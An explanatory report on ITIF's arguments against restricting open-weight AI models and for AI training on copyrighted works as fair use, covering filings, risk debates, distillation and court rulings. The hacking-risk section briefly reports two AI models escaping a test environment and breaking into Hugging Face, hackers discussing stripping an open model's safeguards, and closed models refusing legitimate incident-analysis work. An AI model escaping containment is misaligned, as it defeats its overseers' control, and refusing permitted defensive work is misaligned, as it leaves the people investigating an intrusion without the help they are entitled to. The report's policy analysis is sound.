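# ITIF's case for open AI models and for AI training as fair use

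## What is ITIF, and what does it want from AI policy?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies technology policy and argues for rules that favor innovation. It holds two contested positions on artificial intelligence. It opposes government restrictions on AI models that developers publish for anyone to download, and it wants developers to be free to train models on copyrighted works they have lawfully accessed. Most of the papers behind both positions come from the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of ITIF. The center has staff in Washington, London and Brussels, according to its *About the Center*.

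Robert D. Atkinson founded ITIF as a nonprofit in 2006. Its first principles include that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that economic policy should put raising income per person ahead of redistributing it. Its position on copyright is harder to predict from these principles than its position on open models, because they also include a commitment to intellectual property. ITIF holds that old copyright concerns still apply when a product goes digital, and it counts weak protection among the government policies that hurt innovation worldwide. It also takes credit for research that a New Delhi court relied on when it gave rightsholders a new way to block piracy websites. ITIF therefore has to reconcile its case for AI training with its record of supporting copyright enforcement.

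### Authors, publications and money

The Center publishes long reports, short commentaries, press statements and filings, which are written answers to questions a government agency has put to the public. The form affects the wording. A press statement comments on the day's news in a few paragraphs, while a filing follows the agency's list of questions. The Center's 2024 filing on open models was one of 332 written comments received by NTIA, the telecommunications agency inside the US Commerce Department. ITIF staff also testify, brief officials and run seminars for congressional staff.

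Five authors are important to this report. Daniel Castro, who joined ITIF in 2007, wrote its earliest papers on open AI models and on AI training as fair use. He succeeded Atkinson as president on May 4, 2026 (ITIF 2026), and is also director of the Center, according to the biography beside his *Comments to NTIA on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, the Center's associate director of AI policy, has written most of its 2026 work on copyright and on the copying of AI models. She joined in June 2026 after three terms in the Virginia House of Delegates (ITIF 2026), and had earlier been a senior counsel at AOL.

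Hodan Omaar, who wrote on AI policy in the United States and Asia, has left ITIF, whose *Hodan Omaar* profile now describes her as a former senior policy manager. It is less clear whether Ayesha Bhatti and Matthew Kilcoyne, who wrote on Britain and Europe, are still in their posts. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ayesha Bhatti* page listed Bhatti, a lawyer and former data scientist, as head of digital policy for the UK and EU in July 2026, and its *Matthew Kilcoyne* page listed Kilcoyne as a policy analyst in August. But at the end of November, ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation* page listed only Castro, Maldonado and a research assistant, David Kertai. Either that list is incomplete or Bhatti and Kilcoyne have left since the summer.

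ITIF takes money from both sides of the copyright fight. Its *Our Supporters* page lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in its past fiscal year. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, as well as Disney, NBCUniversal, Universal Music and the Motion Picture Association. This mix makes it hard to argue that AI companies simply buy ITIF's support for AI training. But these rightsholders are very large, and the list has no newspaper publishers or authors' societies, which have the least bargaining power against an AI developer. ITIF does not disclose amounts above the threshold, so outsiders cannot compare the two sides' contributions. The donors are also divided over open models, since Meta has published the weights of its Llama models while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. ITIF says that an internal code of ethics protects its editorial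 independence.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A trained language model is stored as a large file of numbers. In ITIF's *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026), Castro explains that software breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model learns statistical relationships among them. The model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token, and the training program slightly adjusts the numbers after each error to improve the predictions. After trillions of tokens, the billions or trillions of adjusted numbers are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

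The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or with a licensed host. Users send a request and get a reply, so the developer can refuse the request, ban the user or switch the model off. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were temporarily shut down, which led Maldonado to ask Congress for clear rules on when the government may restrict access to a model, according to ITIF's profile *Michelle Lopes Maldonado*.

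The developer of an open model puts its weights online. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with the computing power can then use the model as they like, including for cyberattacks. When the Department of Commerce asked for comments in 2024, it pointed out that a person who holds the weights can more easily fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), which may unlock new uses or remove the developer's safeguards. The developer can later delete its download page, but not the copies on other people's machines. CEPA's *To Save Europe’s AI Future, Choose Openness Over Protectionism* counts this as a strength of open-source software generally, because an open system, unlike a proprietary one, has no owner who can easily shut it down.

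Castro (2024), in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, called models and weights open only if anyone may use, change and share them for free and for any purpose. He called a model partially open if its license restricts use, for example by forbidding commercial use or certain harmful uses. By that test, Meta's Llama 2 was only partially open, because its terms banned illegal activity and deliberate deception. He treated "widely available" as a separate question. To qualify, people must be able to find the file and download it for free, a test he borrowed from a US tax rule on when a charity's documents count as public. A model behind a request form would still count if the website approves every request automatically. Most people in the policy debate use "open model" more loosely, for any model whose weights the public can download, even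 if the training data and code stay secret.

### Training copies and the four factors

Copyright becomes relevant before a model has learned anything. A developer's crawler downloads web pages, and the developer stores them, filters out duplicates and junk, and feeds the result into training. Each step makes copies, and copyright law gives the owner of a work control over copying. Whether the finished weights also contain a copy is a separate question. Castro wrote in 2026 that modern models learn statistical relationships and do not store documents in retrievable form. This fairly describes the usual case but is too strong as a general statement. In his own 2024 filing, he asked for government research into memorization, which he defined as a model outputting its training data verbatim.

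In the United States a developer that copied without permission can defend itself by claiming fair use. The Copyright Act tells courts to weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work, with creative works usually getting more protection than factual ones;
3. the amount and substantiality of the portion used, relative to the whole work;
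4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh these together, case by case, so a developer cannot know in advance that its use is safe. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comment on Request for Information* describes plaintiffs ranging from comedians to the New York Times and Getty Images, who want developers to pay large penalties, destroy the models they trained on the disputed works and promise not to train on copyrighted data again. The EU, by contrast, lets anyone copy publicly accessible works for text and data mining (computational analysis) unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form.

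### The main documents

ITIF has set out its views on open AI models and on AI training as fair use in papers spanning more than three years. The dates below come from the listings of ITIF and the Center for Data Innovation, except those of the two British papers of 2025, which come from ITIF's *Ayesha Bhatti* profile.

- **March 20, 2023:** Castro (2023), in *Critics of Generative AI Are Worrying About the Wrong IP Issues*, defended training on legally accessed works.
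- **September 13, 2023:** ITIF and allied think tanks issued the "Global Declaration on Free and Open AI."
- **March 27, 2024:** Castro asked NTIA not to restrict open models.
- **February 25, 2025:** Bhatti's filing answered a UK government consultation on changing copyright law.
- **May 12, 2025:** Bhatti published "If AI Training Is Theft, Then Everyone's a Thief," a case for a more permissive British law.
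- **March 12, 2026:** Castro's report on publicly available data dealt mainly with personal information.
- **March 18, 2026:** Kilcoyne, in a press statement, said that the lack of copyright reform left the UK lagging in AI.
- **April 26, 2026:** Omaar criticized the disclosure duties in Japan's draft code on AI and intellectual property as technically infeasible.
- **June 9, 2026:** Maldonado distinguished CNN's lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity from the disputes over training data.
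- **June 24, 2026:** Maldonado's filing to the European Commission addressed copyright in Europe.
- **June 26 and July 28, 2026:** Maldonado called for action against unauthorized distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, and then for changes to a bill in Congress on the subject.
- **September 30, 2026:** A Center commentary urged Europe to "double down" on open-source AI.

### The 2023 declaration

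The Global Declaration is the broadest statement of the outlook behind these papers. ITIF timed it as a rebuttal, and its press release, *Think Tanks Issue "Global Declaration on Free and Open AI"* (2023), contrasted it with two public statements from that year, one warning of extinction from AI and the other calling for a pause on large AI experiments. The declaration had 19 signers in the press release and later 21, counting ITIF and its own Center separately. The others are mostly market-oriented think tanks, including the Hayek Institute, the Macdonald-Laurier Institute and Libertad y Desarrollo. No governments or AI developers signed.

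ITIF's *A Global Declaration on Free and Open AI* made eight requests of governments. It asked them not to restrict people from using AI to seek and share information, not to restrict building and sharing models and training data, and not to limit exports of either beyond what legitimate security concerns require. It also asked them to leave artistic and scientific uses of AI alone while protecting the "moral and material interests" that result from using it. On harmful speech, the signers preferred education, fact-checking and labels showing where content came from to censorship. Finally, the declaration asked governments not to manipulate models, to support wide adoption of AI, and to work with companies on standards and trade agreements.

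Two of these requests bear on copyright, although the signers never used the word. Taken literally, a rule against restricting the sharing of training data would stop a government from enforcing copyright against someone who passes around a dataset of pirated books. That goes well beyond Castro's report of six months earlier, which defended only training on data that the developer had accessed legally. The signers also wanted to protect interests arising from the use of AI, which leaves out the writers and artists whose work went into the training data. It seems likelier that the drafters were thinking of censorship and overlooked copyright than that they meant to abolish it for datasets. Either way, the text is a poor guide to ITIF's position on copyright.

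The declaration's definition of "open" is odder. It means transparency, in the sense that governments do not manipulate AI models by banning answers on legitimate topics, requiring particular answers or deliberately biasing training data. Most people would expect a transparency principle to bind the companies that build the models. The press article *Transparency, in the AI of the Beholder* observed that ITIF had reversed the usual meaning of transparency. It also observed that ITIF did not explicitly back open models over closed ones, but made a pro-business argument that both kinds can serve democracy if governments do not interfere.

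The signers defended the freedom to share public code and weights, but they expected open and closed models to compete and took no side between them. Castro took the same position in 2024, when he told NTIA neither to penalize nor to favor open models, though by then he had replaced the political definition of "open" with the technical one. The September 2026 commentary on Europe favors open models more, asking the EU to foster a global ecosystem of them as well as to remove barriers to them. It argues that Europe cannot match the United States and China in closed models but could lead in open ones.

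### Regulate the use, leave the making alone

ITIF thinks governments should act against harmful uses and outputs of AI, but should not restrict how models are built or what material they are trained on. It defends both open models and AI training on this basis.

On open models, Castro told NTIA that the government should "oppose regulations that focus on the development and sharing of AI models" and should instead regulate specific high-risk uses. He gave the example of image recognition, which has thousands of applications. The Department of Transportation would write safety rules for its use in self-driving cars, but the underlying technology would face no general rules. On copyright, Maldonado told the European Commission that regulators should fit any intervention to the size of the harm, and should not curb useful applications of AI to prevent "harms that existing law already addresses."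 Castro's 2026 report similarly recommends focusing on "harmful outputs rather than training inputs," though he was writing about personal data.

The rule is attractive because it puts the burden on whoever does the harm, and because regulators can usually define a bad use more precisely than a dangerous model. It works less well in the hardest parts of the two disputes. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer stop a harmful use, so the law can pursue only the user, who may be anonymous or abroad. Many copyright owners object to the copying itself. Telling them to wait for an infringing output assumes that the copying was lawful, which is what they are contesting in court.

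ITIF also makes exceptions to the rule. Castro's 2026 report proposes a safe harbor from liability for developers who obey websites' opt-out signals and filter out sensitive personal data, which are both conditions on inputs. The larger exception is distillation. ITIF backs legislation against foreign companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Maldonado calls this practice "model theft," a year after Bhatti rejected the word "theft" for training on books and articles. ITIF can answer that the distillers obtained their material without authorization, whereas Castro defended training only on works that developers had accessed legally. That answer is coherent, but it means ITIF's test includes lawful access to the input as well as harm in the output.

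## Why does ITIF oppose restrictions on open models?

ITIF's fullest argument on open models is still the filing Castro sent to NTIA in March 2024. He argued that restrictions would not keep the models from people who mean harm, and would slow American innovation and leave the field to other countries. These claims need separate tests, because a restriction could fail without doing much damage, or work but do too much damage.

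### Innovation and competition

Castro argued that open models let groups with little money build tools that no commercial provider would bother to make, because anyone can fine-tune an open model for a narrow purpose. His example was a nonprofit that adapts a model for healthcare or teaching. He also argued that a company cannot work on every useful property of its model at once, but outside researchers can work on an open model's safety, bias or efficiency, and closed developers can then use the results. Finally, he thought independent testing would help AI gain acceptance in fields such as criminal justice, where people worry about bias and have little reason to trust a vendor's assurances.

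The evidence on adoption mostly supports him. In a 2026 developer survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. But open models reached production 12 points less often, which Mozilla blames on poor tooling. The most common complaint was the cost of computing, which can make even a free model expensive to run. Outside testing is also limited because none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla looked at came with full information about the training data, so testers can see what these models do but often not why.

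On competition, Castro pointed to operating systems and phones, where open and closed products have both found buyers. Consistent with this, half of the developers in Mozilla's survey use both open and closed models. Castro also asked that policy neither penalize nor favor open models. That request is hard to meet because a law can apply to every developer and still penalize open models. For example, only the developer of a closed model could obey a requirement to monitor its users. Castro recognized this problem, warning that rules on building and sharing models can make open development impractical when no central developer runs the project.

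### Marginal risk and the encryption precedent

Castro's main security argument was that NTIA should look at the "relative increase in risk" from open models, which most people in this debate call marginal risk. He thought it inconsistent to treat a language model that explains how to build a bomb as a national security threat, but not a search engine that finds similar instructions. He still asked for oversight and research, concentrated on cases where open models "significantly enhance performance in tasks posing serious security risks" compared with closed models. He therefore compared open models with the internet in the bomb example but with closed models in his recommendation, and the choice of baseline can change whether an open model appears to add risk.

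He argued that even a new risk does not always justify restricting the technology. In his example, cars helped John Dillinger rob banks, and the government responded by founding the FBI and paying for more policing rather than banning cars. The history is shaky, since the bureau dates from 1908, a generation before Dillinger's robberies. States also regulated the cars themselves, by requiring number plates and driving licenses.

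Castro's main precedent was the United States' restriction of strong encryption exports in the early 1990s. In 1991, Phil Zimmermann published Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting messages. The government investigated him because PGP's keys, which were at least 128 bits long, were stronger than the export rules allowed, but it later dropped the case. Castro concluded that the controls stopped American companies and users from protecting themselves without keeping encryption from criminals.

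The comparison with encryption works better for distribution than for production. Public files of either kind cross borders easily. But one programmer could write PGP, while training a leading model takes scarce chips and a large data center, so governments can intervene before there is a model to publish. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of published weights but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The risks also differ, because encryption can hide a criminal's messages, while a model that is good at hacking can break into computers.

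Castro instead proposed countermeasures targeted at specific harms and applied as close as possible to the harmful behavior. For hacking, that would presumably mean faster patching and better policing, though he did not say so.

Castro also rejected compute thresholds, which single out models by the number of operations used to train them. President Biden's 2023 executive order had set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Castro said there was no evidence that models above any such threshold pose novel risks, and cited a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argues that sudden jumps in ability often come from the way researchers score a test. Steady improvement can look sudden when a test gives credit only if every step is right. On a ten-step task scored this way, a model that gets each step right half the time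 passes about 0.1 percent of attempts, and one that gets each step right 90 percent of the time passes 35 percent.

This is less reassuring than Castro made it sound, because breaking into a network also requires every step to work. His doubts about compute as a measure were better founded. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, estimates that training took 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The 2023 threshold would cover Grok 4 but miss Qwen3-Max by a factor of nearly seven, although Luong finds that Chinese labs have come close to the frontier. A threshold can still be an easy way to choose which models to test, but it will miss some important ones.

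### NTIA's answer, and ITIF since

NTIA's July 2024 report advised the government to monitor the most capable models but not to restrict open weights for the time being, because the evidence did not justify restrictions. It did not rule out restricting future models if the evidence changed. Castro got the result he wanted, but NTIA did not adopt his view that restrictions were the wrong tool.

ITIF's next major statement came in March 2025, two months after the Chinese lab DeepSeek surprised Washington with its open model R1. In response to a White House request for ideas for its AI Action Plan, Omaar (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's openness had already made it a preferred choice for many developers in Africa. She treated open models as a form of soft power and urged the government to keep resisting "undue restrictions" on them. By opposing "undue" restrictions, she conceded a little more than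 Castro had. She also wrote of open-source AI's "inherent risks" and wanted countries to cooperate on incident reporting, safety benchmarks and evaluations of models already in use.

By September 2026, the Center for Data Innovation was treating Chinese open models as a problem in themselves. In its *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet* (2026), Patrick Grady warned the West against depending on China's authoritarian government or using AI tuned to Communist Party principles. He wanted Europe to help build a trusted alternative.

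Neither Omaar nor Grady addressed whether the US government should stop Americans from using Chinese models. In 2024, Castro told NTIA to oppose restrictions on the flow of model weights across borders. Taken literally, that includes restrictions on imports. But he wrote it two years before the question became urgent, so it is weak evidence of ITIF's current view.

### Kimi K3 and the fight over distillation

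Whether to restrict open models became an urgent question on July 16, 2026, when the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40 percent lower cost. Moonshot published the weights on July 27. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, US officials floated emergency powers over transactions involving Chinese models, a ban on their use in government, and warning letters from regulators.

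Industry replied with a letter dated July 24, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signers argued, much as Castro had in 2024, that open weights spread access, create competition and let more people find flaws. They were franker than he was about the danger, acknowledging that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They did not mention China. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, pointed out that the signers had commercial reasons to sign, since NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models and companies such as Replit build products on them. The signers included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which fund ITIF directly or through a parent company. Anthropic, another donor, did not sign, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a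 ban on open models.

Officials also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. Developers routinely distill their own models, so the dispute is about permission and scale. LawAI cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese labs had about 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) named Moonshot as one of the three. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* reports that in September, US agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their strategy. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and distillation a neutral, common technique.

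The general charge looks sound. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The specific charge about Kimi K3 is much weaker. Moonshot denies it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security, thought Fable 5 had appeared too late to have much effect. ITIF wants action against unauthorized distillation, but that does not commit it to a view on whether Americans should be allowed to download the resulting models.

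Washington did not impose a general ban. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) found in mid-October that the government had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist over distillation and was relying on procurement bans, technical defenses and support for American open models.

### Did China fill the void?

Castro predicted that if the United States restricted its own open models, China and others would supply them instead. It never did, and China took the lead anyway. In July 2026, Chinese open models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Mozilla found seven Chinese-built open models in the August top ten. These figures cover only OpenRouter and probably overstate China's share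 of all AI use, but Luong also reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

Restrictions on open models do not seem to explain why American labs kept their best models closed or why Chinese labs turned to open ones. American labs did so largely to protect trade secrets, as Luong explains, and no regulator required it. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, begins its account of China's open models with two shocks in late 2022: American controls on advanced chips and the launch of ChatGPT. *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems*, by Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), suggests that containment may have encouraged open development. If so, an American restriction was part of the cause, but it applied to chips rather than open models. Luong leaves open whether China chose openness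 or adopted it out of necessity. State policy also plays a part. The Atlantic Council notes that Alibaba resumed publishing its flagship weights days after Xi Jinping praised open-source AI in July 2026.

Castro and others therefore cannot cite China's lead as proof of his forecast. The forecast could still be right, because a restriction might have made the American position even worse.

In June 2026, a Commerce Department order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days, which is the closest thing to a test of whether restricting American models helps Chinese developers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Model Panic* that it did. But both Anthropic models were closed, and the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM 5.2 one day after the order, too soon for the order to have prompted it. R Street also gives no usage figures showing that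 users switched.

Castro's other claim, that Washington can do little to stop open models released abroad, has held up much better. American officials had no direct power over Moonshot's decision to publish. They can still affect the resources available to foreign labs through chip controls and defenses against distillation, so the claim is strongest for models that already exist.

### Marginal risk when the model can hack

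A model that can break into computer networks is the hardest case for ITIF's argument against restrictions. Castro wanted the government to give priority to this kind of case.

The added risk compared with the internet is plainly large. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a closed model that had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in the OpenBSD operating system and the FFmpeg video software. According to R Street, it could also carry out multi-step exploits on its own. A search engine only returns instructions, which a person must then understand and carry out.

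An open model poses a risk that an equally capable closed model with working safeguards does not, because nobody can make the open model refuse harmful requests. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the national security think tank CNAS, cites US government tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all. Releasing open models with better safeguards would help only partly. R Street itself reports that hackers on Russian-language platforms discussed how to remove GLM 5.2's safeguards. Closed models can be misused too, as the 24,000 fraudulent accounts show, but their developers can at least close an account.

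The added risk looks smallest when a new model is compared with open models that are already public. Anthropic at first let only selected organizations use Mythos. Within weeks, R Street reports, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results from older open models on the same code. This is evidence that withholding one model does not contain a capability, although flaws are easier to find in code where someone has already found them. Comparing new models with public ones also has a defect that Castro did not discuss. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes the test, but the total risk can still grow.

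How soon open models reach a given level therefore matters a great deal. Mozilla estimates the delay from the length of tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long the tasks take people. The best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the delay is 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines scores from many benchmarks, gets about four months, the figure Grady used. Mozilla signed the industry letter and has an interest in a small gap, but Epoch's similar result makes its estimate more credible.

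Hacking ability may not follow this average, since Mozilla finds that open models lead in some areas and trail well behind in others. Either way, a ban on American open models would not prevent a Chinese release. The delay does give defenders a few months to find and patch flaws with closed models before everyone has the same ability.

Open models can help defenders too. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face investigated, Anthropic's closed models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack the same as launching one. Hugging Face instead used a version of GLM 5.2 to work out how the intrusion had happened. This supports Castro's view that restrictions can deprive defenders of tools they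 need. But the benefit should face the same marginal test as the risk, and a closed developer could have met the need by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals. Amodei doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers and thinks the reverse is at least as likely, and one incident is not enough evidence to settle the question.

### Safety tests or a ban?

Just Security proposes testing every capable model, American or Chinese, for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and letting only those that pass onto the US market. Applying the same tests to both countries' models answers the charge of protectionism, and China already screens models before their public release there. But the proposal conflicts with ITIF's preferences. Castro opposed rules on sharing models, and Omaar wanted the government to focus on evaluating models after deployment,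 because real risks depend on use. Her approach has a serious weakness for open models, because thousands of people may have copies by the time testers find a dangerous ability. ITIF argued in September 2026 that a government-mandated kill switch is neither universally feasible nor sufficient. If so, the case for testing before release is stronger, because there may be no way to switch off the copies afterwards.

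Just Security's plan has the same problem where it relies on withdrawing a model after later tests reveal a flaw. A regulator could stop cloud companies from hosting the model but couldn't stop people from running copies they already have. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to an American company that runs Chinese software on its own servers, or to a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe.

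CNAS opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring them, and wants the United States to weaken China's developers directly. Brookings replies that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and points to the high prices that followed American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It also says that supporters of restrictions offer little or no evidence of a security threat. That is too dismissive given the government's findings about weak safeguards, though those findings don't prove that anyone has done serious harm with these models. R Street replies that controlling one provider does not control the capability, and it prefers voluntary federal guidelines and better tools for checking models. Both replies resemble Castro's reasoning, but neither comes from ITIF. ITIF's 2024 and 2025 filings predate the models that made the hacking problem acute, and under Castro's own test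 that problem would now deserve more weight than he gave it.

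## Why does ITIF say AI may train on copyrighted works?

Castro made ITIF's basic case in March 2023, and ITIF's later papers mostly refine it. He argued that generative AI should obey intellectual property law but should not be held to a higher standard than human creators. He reasoned that if a person may learn from a novel without asking the novelist, a developer may train a model on it. Most of his replies to critics rely on this comparison, so much of the case depends on whether the comparison is sound.

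### The five complaints

Castro disagreed with critics who called training a model theft. He compared it to watching a video legally and then filming something original, which isn't theft. He did agree that piracy is theft, and saw little difference between watching an illegal stream and watching a shoplifted DVD.

Castro disagreed with those who said that developers should ask permission. He argued that anyone may study a painting in a gallery, or practice a song from Spotify hundreds of times, without the owner's consent. He added that photographers may take pictures of public sculptures, though not sell them. The sculpture example is weaker than he suggested, because a photograph is itself a copy and the US exemption for pictures of public architecture covers buildings but not sculptures.

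On payment, Castro pointed out that museums and bookshops do not charge future artists more than anyone else. He also thought critics overestimated how much any one creator contributes. His example was the painter Thomas Kinkade, the most popular artist in a sample of the images used to train Stable Diffusion. Castro put Kinkade's 9,268 images at 0.0015 percent of the dataset, but he divided a count from a sample of 12 million images by the full 600 million. Kinkade's share of the sample was about 0.08 percent, some fifty times higher. The sample favored attractive images, so the true share is probably between the two figures. Both are small, so Castro's broader point still holds. But it doesn't show that creators are owed nothing, because many tiny contributions can add up to most of a model's value.

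Artists also objected to models that imitate their style. The law supports Castro on this point because copyright protects particular works, not styles. Anyone may commission a poem in the style of Dr. Seuss, for example. This answers the artists' legal complaint, but not their economic complaint that an illustrator may lose work to a cheap imitation that doesn't infringe copyright.

Castro rejected the last complaint, that models make collages of other people's work. He said that a model asked for a duck on the moon generates a new picture from statistical patterns rather than searching for the closest existing one. He conceded that models can sometimes replicate training content, and said artists should sue when that happens.

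ITIF's press release was less cautious than the report. In the release, Castro said that attempts to stop training "merely reflect the latest AI techno panic." In the report, he left the legal question to the courts, saying only that they had precedent for finding most uses lawful. He did not analyze the four fair use factors.

### What counts as legal access?

Castro defended training on "legally accessed" works but never defined the phrase. It clearly covers public web pages, and it excludes files that a developer gets by bypassing a paywall or password.

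He was more lenient about pirated copies that a developer unintentionally collects from the open web. He wrote that the government should act against the pirate sites, not the model, and compared the developer to an artist who learns from a museum painting that later turns out to be stolen.

The comparison fits a crawler that picks up pirated text by accident, but not Anthropic or Meta, which deliberately downloaded books from pirate libraries. The two best-known American rulings in favor of AI training therefore involve conduct that Castro did not defend in his report.

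### Is training like reading?

The most obvious difference is that a reader doesn't make a copy, while a developer makes several and may keep them to train again later. The US Copyright Office rejected the comparison partly for this reason in its May 2025 report on generative AI training. It noted that fair use does not excuse everything people do to learn, and that a student, for example, cannot copy a whole library to get an education. Castro's examples have the same weakness, because the museum visitor bought a ticket and Spotify pays for its music.

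Castro noted that Google's LaMDA model trained on 1.56 trillion words. A 100,000-word novel would be about one part in 16 million of that, which supports his point that no single book matters much. But no human reads that much, and copyright law developed around people who read slowly, forget most of what they read and can write only a limited number of books.

Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed on the objection about markets within days of each other in June 2025. William Alsup, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, took a view close to Castro's. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting to schools teaching children to write well because those children may grow up to compete with the authors. Vince Chhabria, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, thought this comparison missed the point, because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works very quickly.

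Chhabria's argument is stronger. People tolerate free learning by humans partly because it produces competitors at a manageable rate, which may not be true of software. The analogy to human learning still shows that learning from a work is not inherently wrong, but it can't show that learning at any scale is harmless.

### Do models store their training data?

By 2026 ITIF was also making the technical argument that models do not store their training data. Its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* repeats this argument and adds that patterns kept in the weights are not reproductions "in a legally meaningful sense."

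Some books are clear exceptions. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave open models 50-token passages from published books and calculated the probability that each model would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book.

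That test is demanding because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An even chance over 50 tokens requires an average of 0.5^(1/50), or about 98.6 percent, per token. A model that had learned only the general patterns of English, or of children's fantasy, could not predict the text nearly that accurately. The researchers also found that the models had not memorized most books nearly this thoroughly. Memorization seems to be concentrated in famous texts that appear many times in the training data.

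The file could be a copy even if, as ITIF could reply, it contains only numbers. A compressed photograph is also only numbers, and it can be a copy. A Munich court took this view in November 2025, when it held that OpenAI's models had reproduced German song lyrics by memorizing them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the images. The Copyright Office's position falls between these two and seems the most sensible. In its view, whether the weights infringe depends on whether the model has retained a substantial part of a particular work.

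Whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on matters less to the case for training than ITIF's emphasis suggests. Judge Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models contained compressed copies of the authors' books, and still ruled that training was fair use. The question matters more for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can skip the kind of filter Anthropic used to keep memorized passages from reaching users. If the weights do contain a copy of a book, publishing them may also distribute the book. ITIF defends both open weights and unlicensed training, but its papers don't address this problem.

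### How the courts have ruled

In *Bartz*, Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent central library. Alsup held that training was fair use, and so was scanning the books Anthropic had bought. He held that keeping the pirated library was not fair use, and he sent that claim to trial.

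Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the court approved the deal in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That description is misleading because Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training, and the company paid to settle piracy claims.

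In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training Llama on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria ruled for Meta, largely because the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, but said that in many circumstances training without permission would be illegal. He was most interested in what he called market dilution. A model trained on romance novels could flood the market with new ones and reduce sales of novels written by people, even if no output copied anything. The plaintiffs had barely raised this argument and had no evidence for it. They argued instead that Llama could reproduce their text, but Meta's expert could not get it to produce more than 50 tokens from any of their books.

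A court reached the opposite conclusion in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross, a startup, built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each with a legal question and several passages from judicial opinions, according to Judge Montgomery-Reeves's appeals court opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). The writers based many questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. In February 2025, Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the District of Delaware, found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its use of them was not fair use.

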